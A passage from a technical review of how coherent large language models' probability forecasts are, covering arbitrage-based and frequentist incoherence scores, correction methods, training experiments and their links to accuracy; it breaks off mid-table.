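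Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the errors. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into equations that hold for coherent forecasts. All four models deviated from these equations in much the same way people do. The average deviation was small when an equation had the same number of probabilities on each side and larger when one side had more.

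A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. In the theory of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person imagines N cases and blends the frequency of the event among them with a prior belief centred on 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and the prior has strength β, the average answer is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

If N = 8 and β = 1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B", the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two sum to 0.60, although they should sum to 0.50. Checking the equation P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) would not reveal the problem. With B at 0.4 and "A and B" at 0.2, both sides equal 0.76, because the pull toward 0.5 adds 0.06 to each.

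The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. People can do worse than newer models on such tests. A study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), found violations in 58.5% of people's judgments and 18.8% of GPT-5's.

### Ten rules and two scores

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The study used ten rules, each with 500 groups of questions. Of each 500, 200 came from questions on forecasting websites and 300 from questions written from news articles. Because of the cost, o1-preview answered only 50 groups per rule.

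They needed a common unit to compare violations of different rules. Their main score, mentioned in the previous section, is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts with the model's forecasts as its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ by buying or selling earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

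For negation, suppose the model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The total profit is

2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if the event happens, and

2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, and it is then

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever the outcome. A profit of 0.01 is the threshold for a failure.

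For small errors, this market score grows with the square of the gap. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 miss the required total by a tenth as much as forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but their score is 0.0001, a hundredth as large. The arbitrage profit defined at the start, which caps the total stake, falls only tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. Averages of the market score therefore depend heavily on the largest errors.

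The conditional rule requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Its scoring formula treats the product and the forecast for "A and B" as two forecasts for one event. If the model assigns 0.5 to A, 0.6 to "B given A" and 0.2 to "A and B", the product is 0.30. Comparing that with 0.20 gives a score of about 0.013, so the forecasts fail the test. Most of the other rules have no simple formula, and a program computes their scores numerically.

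The second score, which they call frequentist, is based on an imaginary forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the future n times. Such a forecaster's answers contain sampling error, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The score measures how large the gap is relative to that error, leaving out n. For negation it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)),

with a tiny constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.14, which again marks the limit for a failure. A forecaster who ran about 330 simulations per question would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. This score grows in proportion to the gap, so it gives less weight to a few big errors.

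The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check by the market score.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) within the Boole–Fréchet bounds | 24% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) within the Boole–Fréchet bounds | 48% | 48% |
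| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% | 57% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals its average over whether B happens | 47% | 45% |

These results are for a 2024 model, and current models may do much better, but the differences between rows are still informative. Negation, paraphrase, "and–or" and "but" require an equality, so any large enough error violates them. Implication and the "and" bounds allow a range of answers, so an error violates them only if it takes a forecast outside that range.

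The "or" bounds also allow a range, yet o1-mini failed them twice as often as the "and" bounds. The two ranges have the same width for any given P(A) and P(B), because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so a narrower range can't explain the difference. The model apparently handled the "or" questions worse.

The average market score for negation on the website questions was 0.07, the same score that forecasts of 50% for an event and 75% for its negation would get. The average frequentist score was 0.26, which corresponds to a gap of about 18 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. The market score corresponds to a larger typical gap because squaring gives the worst groups more weight.

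### Consistency and accuracy

A consistency check is more useful if it also indicates which forecasters are accurate. Paleka and colleagues computed the correlation between each forecaster's average market score and its Brier score, leaving out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. A positive correlation means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column of this table shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

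| Check | Website questions | News questions | Passes with 50% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
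| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the only three that an uninformed forecaster fails. Two of those three also have the highest correlations on the website questions. This makes sense because a check that someone can pass without knowing anything is unlikely to show who knows more.

The correlation also depends on the choice of score. For the expected evidence check on website questions, it is 0.20 with the market score and 0.77 with the frequentist score. For the "but" check, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.67.

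Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that the trends may not hold for later ones. With twelve forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.92 would still be clearly positive, but it is the highest of many they computed.

They also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation may reflect general ability. For comparison, they correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score had only slightly higher correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional checks correlated much more strongly than the exam on both sets, so they are the best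 evidence that an auditor can learn something about a model's accuracy from its consistency, beyond what its general ability indicates. But this evidence comes from comparing different forecasters, so it doesn't show that a single forecaster's more consistent answers are the accurate ones.

### Correcting forecasts with one rule

The trader's consistent prices could serve as better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a forecasting program on this idea, using GPT-4o-mini. To answer a question, the program writes a related one, such as the negation, gets a forecast for each, and returns the trader's price for the original question. If the forecasts are 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its negation, the program answers 0.45.

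This correction does not guarantee that the corrected answers satisfy even the rule it uses. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program uses the second answer to correct the first to about 0.55, but it uses the third to correct the second to about 0.65. To reduce the remaining gap, the researchers applied the correction to its own results, up to four levels deep. Each level reduced inconsistency further, especially for negation, but doubled the number of model calls, so four levels took 16 calls per question.

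The corrected forecasts did not reliably improve on the other checks. Correcting each question against its own negation does nothing to link it to other questions, and it can even create a new violation, as in this example:

| Event | Forecast | Forecast for its negation | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Before the correction, "A and B" was less likely than A, as it should be. Afterwards it is more likely.

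Accuracy did not reliably improve either. This is consistent with the earlier result that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones always lowers the Brier score, because that result concerns the average over all the forecasts in the group, and the researchers scored only the forecast for the original question. In the first row of the table, the correction lowers the average over A and its negation by only 0.0025, from 0.305 to 0.3025 if A happens and from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it doesn't. The score for A alone worsens from 0.25 to 0.3025 if A happens and improves to 0.2025 if it doesn't.

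The correction in effect averages two estimates from the same model. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the estimates, such as a random slip in one of them, but not errors they share, such as a mistaken view of how an election is going.

### Training on outcomes

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast better and then checked whether it had also become more consistent. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained it on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit in 2025, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the stated probability fitted the outcome, but not on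 whether answers agreed with each other.

They then ran the ten checks on the set of questions that resolve by 2028. The table shows how much the average scores changed. Negative numbers mean fewer or smaller violations.

| Check | Market score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|
| And | −75% | −42% |
| Implication | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| But | −31% | −14% |
| Or | −12% | +28% |
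| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but the detailed results support only 15% and 4%. Even the 15% overstates how much the forecasts changed, because the market score grows roughly with the square of the gap. Shrinking every gap by about 8% would lower the score by 15%.

The model's consistency on negation, the simplest rule, got clearly worse. For "or", the two scores moved in opposite directions, which could happen if training removed some large errors and added many small ones. Chandak and colleagues tested one trained model and give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the changes may be chance. Their results are better evidence that the training improved accuracy than that it made the model coherent.

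### Separate chats and a single chat

*From Prompts to Posteriors* compares answers from separate chats with answers from one continuous chat. The researchers built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same event, and ten used a series of six thresholds, such as a share price falling below $150, $140 and so on down to $100. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 2025), Gemma 4 (an open Google model from 2026) and the older Qwen 2.5.

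When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked in a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

Some of the violations were serious. Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not.

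But the study counted every deviation, however small. Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. These forecasts have a market score of only 0.0025, so Paleka and colleagues would not have counted them as a violation. The forecasts about Taiwan score 0.079 and would be a violation under either definition. In the threshold scenarios, six forecasts form 15 pairs, and a reversal in any one pair was enough for a violation.

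A few scenarios also contained faulty relations. One treated Elon Musk still being head of Tesla as the negation of his being "removed" before 2027. If Musk resigned, neither would be true, so the two probabilities could coherently sum to less than 1. Another treated courts "blocking" postal voting restrictions as equivalent to courts "striking down" the restrictions. The paper lists Qwen's forecasts of 70% and 60% for these as a contradiction, but they are coherent because a court can block a rule temporarily and later uphold it.

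The drop in violations within a single chat has more than one cause. Jhang notes in a similar comparison that answers from separate calls vary randomly, while a joint question shows the model the rule. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary somewhat, which would by itself produce some violations across separate chats. A study has to ask the same question more than once to distinguish unstable answers from contradictory ones.

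### A cause that the model has to infer

Potash did this in October 2026 with seven recent models. The test uses the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected evidence check. If z ranges over the possible states of some hidden cause, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

One item concerned reports from three news sources on whether a textile plant would close. Careful sources were right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the item gave each source's past record. The model had to infer the probability that a particular newspaper was careful. It was asked for the probabilities below in five separate calls.

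| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the newspaper careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the newspaper careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the newspaper is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the newspaper is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which matches the first answer. Other items involved machine faults or claims made up of several linked parts. Some items gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually".

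Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the one assembled from its other answers in log-odds, where the log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model said 0.35 for the textile plant and its other answers were correct, the gap would be about 0.2.

| Model | Mean gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap | 95% interval for persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
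|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.13 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.14 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.40 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00–0.32 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10–0.40 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.25 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15–0.48 | 1,100 |

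The mean gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The difference between these two models could be due to chance, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

Models had little trouble with simpler checks. When a model gave separate probabilities for each state of the hidden cause, they typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. However, these questions include all the evidence, so they are easier than the ones that asked o1-mini for an open-ended forecast and its negation.

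### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

To distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions, Potash asked some items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three gaps for one item are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, the answers are unstable, but the gaps average zero. If the gaps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the contradiction persists in all three wordings.

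The calculation assumes that each gap is the sum of a persistent part, the same in every wording, and noise with variance σ². The spread among the three wordings gives an estimate of σ². Averaging the three gaps for an item still leaves noise with variance σ²/3, which has to come off:

persistent gap² = (mean of the squared average gaps) − σ²/3.

Without this subtraction, a noisy but coherent model would seem to have a persistent contradiction. Potash asked each wording once, so the noise includes ordinary variation between runs as well as the effect of the wording.

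Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice as large. Averaging answers over several wordings should therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave a substantial part of Gemini's. In every wording, DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because the persistent gap is computed by squaring the errors before averaging, which gives those few items more weight.

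The intervals are wide because they are based on 57 items. Opus's estimated persistent gap is zero, but its true gap could still be larger than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

The persistent gaps had little common direction. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its assembled ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. For most models, the differences between items were far larger than any overall tendency, so an auditor can't correct a model's answers by subtracting a constant. Zhu and Griffiths, by contrast, found a shared pattern in models from 2023, although the two studies tested different rules.

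The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts described only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On the simpler items that stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055.

### How much a gap reveals about accuracy

Every item in this test has a correct probability, so Potash could compare each gap with the error in the direct answer. Larger gaps were associated with larger errors in all seven models, with Spearman rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

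Part of this link is mechanical. The gap can't exceed the sum of the errors in the two answers:

gap ≤ error of direct answer + error of assembled answer.

If the two answers differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Because of this arithmetic, the gap would correlate with the direct answer's error even if the two answers' errors were unrelated. If those errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.37. The lowest of the seven correlations is barely above that. The higher ones suggest that a large gap also marks items on which the model does poorly in general, but the study doesn't measure the two effects separately.

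A large gap is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but doesn't show how to correct it. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the assembled answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, the assembled answer was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

Combining a model's answers to smaller questions sometimes reveals a mistake in its answer to the main question. One question was what share of 300 batteries would have kept their capacity if all of them had been charged slowly. The batteries came from two production lines, and some had been charged slowly and others quickly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share among the batteries that actually were charged slowly. That figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, whose batteries held up better under slow charging than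 the other line's. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were all correct, and combining them gives the right answer, 0.605.

### Reasoning length

The two most coherent models in Potash's test also reasoned the least, at 400 to 500 tokens per answer. But the seven models differ in other ways too, and a hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and widen the gap. It is fairer to compare each model's answers across the three wordings of the same item. In that comparison, the length of the reasoning had little or no correlation with the size of the gap. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every confidence interval included zero.

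Turning reasoning on can greatly change a model's answers. In another part of *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the researchers asked models to identify an invented protein from the result of an experiment. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 answered 0.643 and 0.357 with reasoning off, and gave the exact figures with it on. It then typically rechecked its arithmetic for thousands of tokens. All the models in Potash's comparison had reasoning on, so the additional tokens may often have gone into rechecking finished work.

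## Studies that test whole sets of events

Andrews and Sarkar solved the exact linear program for each set of answers they collected, rather than checking one rule at a time. Their results therefore include every contradiction within a set, including those that involve many questions.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

The questions are about stock returns because the logical relations follow directly from the numbers. The model received a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. On this scale, the next day's return could fall into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These bins are the atoms. The 14 questions cover every event made up of one, two or three bins: four single bins, six pairs and four triples.

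A coherent forecaster can choose only three of these answers freely, because three bin probabilities determine the fourth, and the four together determine the remaining answers. Almost any slip therefore makes the set incoherent.

The sample covers two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. Most of the work used GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released just before that period, so its training data could not have included the returns. The model answered each question five times, in separate sessions and to four decimal places. Including the variants below, the study collected 365,100 answers, 345,500 of them from this model.

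The set of answers mentioned earlier, with forecasts of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring bins and 0.8167 for the two combined, leads to these bets:

| Return | Forecast | Bet | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket | −0.1333 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket | −0.1278 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket | 0.2722 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0111** |

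If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the small bins and pays out a third on the large one. Otherwise no ticket pays out. The bettor makes 0.0111 units either way. Raising the first two forecasts to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the third to 0.8056 removes the contradiction.

Most sets were closer to coherent than this one. GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals can't explain an average this large, but on most stock-days the errors were smaller than rounding to whole percentages could cause.

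Forecasts for the distant future were worse. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure.

### Fifteen models compared

Fourteen other models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the next-day questions once each. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, at 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, had the highest, at 0.1994, not far below the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything.

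Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score.

The range is narrow partly because nobody can predict the next day's return well. If returns followed a bell curve, with about 16% in each outer bin and 34% in each inner one, a forecaster who knew these percentages exactly would still average about 0.205. Accuracy might differ more between models on questions with more predictable answers.

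The two rankings largely agreed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.75 to 0.97 if the fifteen models were independent, but five are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6. Some models' training data may also have included the sample period's returns, which would improve their Brier scores. As in the study by Paleka and colleagues, general ability could account for much of the correlation.

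### Questions that link stocks or days

For each of the 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar also showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of both stocks. Adding the 16 joint questions, such as whether stock A would land in the lowest bin and stock B in the highest, raised average profit by the 0.0024 mentioned earlier. That increase is larger than the entire profit in the single-stock test. Even without the joint questions, showing the second stock's returns made the answers about one stock less coherent.

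Questions about several days had a similar effect. The largest set covered four days, with 248 questions and 256 atoms.

More questions give a bettor more opportunities, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions: the four bins for stock A and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events split one of A's bins into all its possible combinations with stock B, so the answers had to satisfy

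P(A in bin 1) = Σⱼ P(A in bin 1 and B in bin j).

In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event involved a different bin of A, so no such equation applied. The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed ones, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

These comparisons show that the number of questions is not the only cause, but they don't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. The model answered each question in a separate session, with no information about which set the question would belong to. The linked sets reveal more of the errors already in the answers because they have one more equation that errors can violate.

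### Asking all 14 questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding could cause. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent than asking about each one separately.

This fits the earlier finding in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that contradictions are rarer within a single chat. The paper concludes that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next.

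*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that part of the improvement may come from simple arithmetic. The model can choose four bin probabilities that sum to 1, then add combinations of them to answer the other ten questions.

Joint questions can give a user coherent forecasts, but someone has to know which questions are related. With 10,000 questions, the user would have to divide them among many prompts, and the answers to related questions in different prompts could still conflict.

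Averaging repeated answers reduced the arbitrage profit much less, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. The profit from the averaged answers can't exceed the average profit from the separate runs, but here it was only slightly lower.

### Remarks that should not matter

In another test, Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the user to the prompt. Six of them significantly increased incoherence. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect, as did a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". The most harmful notes raised the average profit about tenfold.

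A small shift towards 70% would be enough to do this. Suppose the four bin probabilities sum to 1, and the note moves every answer 5% of the way towards 0.70. The four answers then sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each bin is guaranteed a profit of 0.0225 per unit staked, about ten times the usual profit. Andrews and Sarkar don't report whether the answers moved this way.

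A forecaster could reasonably treat someone's optimism about a stock as weak evidence, but that evidence should raise the probabilities of some bins and lower those of others, leaving the total at 1.

Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline increased it greatly. Giving the model the number of past returns in each bin reduced incoherence, but telling it to count them itself and adjust the result raised it considerably. This may be because the supplied counts are the same in every session, while the model may count or adjust differently each time.

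### From stock returns to other questions

All these results come from one subject, and the experiments with different prompts used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar chose it because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent, so other models may respond differently. They also haven't shown that the fifteen models would rank the same with other prompts. Even their largest set of events is small compared with a catalogue of thousands of free-form questions, and the logical relations among its events were known from the start.

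Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured how far forecasts were from the coherent polytope for 1,876 groups of more varied questions, taken from Polymarket and the collection of Paleka and colleagues. Kotawala divided the questions in each group among four models and adjusted each model's forecasts separately to make them coherent. After combining the forecasts, Kotawala found that between 33% and 94% of the groups were still incoherent.

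In one example, four sessions each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI start-up IPO of 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the answers summed to 2.50, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.375. Telling the models that the options formed a complete set did not solve the problem, and neither did web searches or asking another model to combine the answers. Having every model answer every question and averaging their coherent forecasts does work, because an average of coherent forecasts is also coherent, but it needs four times as many answers.

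FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine forecasting agents, which are models that research a question before answering, on 1,430 free-form questions with known outcomes. Another model checked each agent's forecasts for inconsistencies and adjusted the forecasts to correct them. The average size of these adjustments, which the company used as its measure of inconsistency, ranged from 0.96 to 2.04 percentage points per question across the agents. Agents with smaller average adjustments tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.85).

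This measure covers more than whether forecasts obey the laws of probability. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that Austria is by far the most likely target. The arbitrage profit is zero, but a reviewer would lower the figure for Austria.

The reviewer's corrections improved the Brier score of all nine agents, four of them significantly. But the reviewer used its own knowledge of the world, so the gain may come partly from adding a second forecast. An agent could also seem consistent because its forecasts tend to match the reviewer's. These results therefore don't measure how much a purely logical correction would help.

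### Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts

Correcting incoherent forecasts using logic alone can guarantee a better score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score in every atom. This holds for the Brier score and any other continuous scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score only when they state the probabilities they believe. No other set of forecasts can do at least as well as a coherent one in every atom.

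For the Brier score, the nearest coherent forecasts in straight-line distance provide the improvement, as mentioned earlier. The proof is short. Let p be the stated forecasts, q the nearest coherent ones, and w the answers in any atom, coded 0 or 1. Write |p − q|² for the sum of squared differences between p and q. Then

|p − w|² = |p − q|² + |q − w|² + 2 Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(qᵢ − wᵢ).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from q towards w would come closer to p. The polytope is convex, so that step would stay inside it, and q would not be the nearest point. Therefore

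|q − w|² ≤ |p − w|² − |p − q|².

Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Predd and colleagues give an example in which event E implies event F, but the forecasts are 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both.

| Outcome | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
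| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Each forecast moves by 0.20, so the guaranteed improvement is 2 × 0.20² = 0.08. The guarantee applies only to the total, because the forecast for E gets worse if both events happen.

The guaranteed improvement is small when the incoherence is small, because it depends on the square of the distance. For the stock forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, correcting the contradiction guarantees an improvement of only about 0.00003 in the average Brier score over the 14 questions. For Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.1994, the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.0028. That is still much smaller than the gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

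The linear program for the arbitrage profit minimises the largest change to any forecast, and its solution can make the Brier score worse. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning and an unrelated event a 50% chance. Lowering the parties to 50% requires changes of 0.10, so the program may also move the unrelated forecast to 60%, since this doesn't increase the largest change. If one party wins and the unrelated event doesn't happen, the total squared error rises from 0.77 to 0.86. To guarantee that the score doesn't get worse, an auditor has to minimise the sum of squared changes instead.

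The assumed relations must also be correct. An auditor who assumed that only one player could win the 2024 World Blitz title would change forecasts of 60% for Carlsen and 50% for Nepomniachtchi to 55% and 45%. Both players won, so this change would raise the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.505. Kotawala found clear improvements in the Brier score for three kinds of relation but only a borderline improvement for "or" questions, and suggests that the outcomes of some of those questions broke the assumed rule.

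The guarantee doesn't cover the share of correct answers either. When Dragonevskiy corrected an untrained model's answers to factual questions, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on negation pairs but fell by 3.3 points on pairs that asked the same thing in two formats. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it 55% in one format and 40% in the other. Changing both to 47.5% improves the Brier score but reduces the number of correct answers from one to none, because both are now below 50%.

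### Arbitrage profit as a training signal

Correcting the answers leaves the model unchanged. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training to teach the model to give more coherent answers. Software would create events with known relations, ask the model about them and solve the linear program. This requires neither human ratings nor real outcomes, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited. Andrews also suggests varying the wording of the questions and having a second model look for sets of questions that expose contradictions.

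The winning bets show how each answer should change. If bᵢ is the best stake on event i and the best bets are unique, a small rise in the forecast pᵢ changes the profit by −bᵢ times that rise. Training therefore raises the forecasts the bettor buys and lowers those the bettor sells. In the stock example, it would push the forecasts for the two smaller bins up and the forecast for the combined bin down with equal force, and leave the other 11 answers alone.

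Andrews doesn't recommend training on this penalty alone, because a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

Theory also gives a reason to expect contradictions from ordinary training, which teaches a model to predict text. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text written in equal parts by two authors. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it, and they tend to write in different styles. If the first author wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in the other, a perfect predictor gives the claim a 70% chance in the first style and a 30% chance in the second. A bettor who buys the claim at the lower probability and sells it at the higher one is guaranteed a profit of 0.20 per unit staked.

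Style is evidence about the author, so the predictor has made no mistake. But when a user chooses how to phrase a question, the style is no longer evidence about the claim. More data or a larger model would not remove this conflict, because the usual training objective never compares answers to the same question asked in different styles.

### Dragonevskiy's training experiments

Dragonevskiy first measured how incoherent several small models were, planning to stop if the median profit was below 0.05 for all of them. Every median was below 0.05, but Dragonevskiy looked more closely and found larger contradictions between the models' answers to a statement and its negation, and between their answers to the same question in Russian and in English. Dragonevskiy then set new criteria and ran training experiments that targeted these two problems.

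The first experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each negation pair, the penalty was |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|/2, and for each pair of formats it was half the difference between the two answers. These are the exact arbitrage profits for such pairs. The full training objective was

task loss + λ × profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where the task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions, p is the model's probability for a statement, t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and λ and μ set the weights. The last term is the calibration term, a Brier score on statements with known answers. It left out statements about invented subjects, for which 50% is a sensible answer.

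The table shows results on statements the model had not seen in training. The version without the calibration term had four runs, and the other trained versions had ten.

| Training | Negation profit (median) | Format profit (mean) | Correct facts | Correct reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
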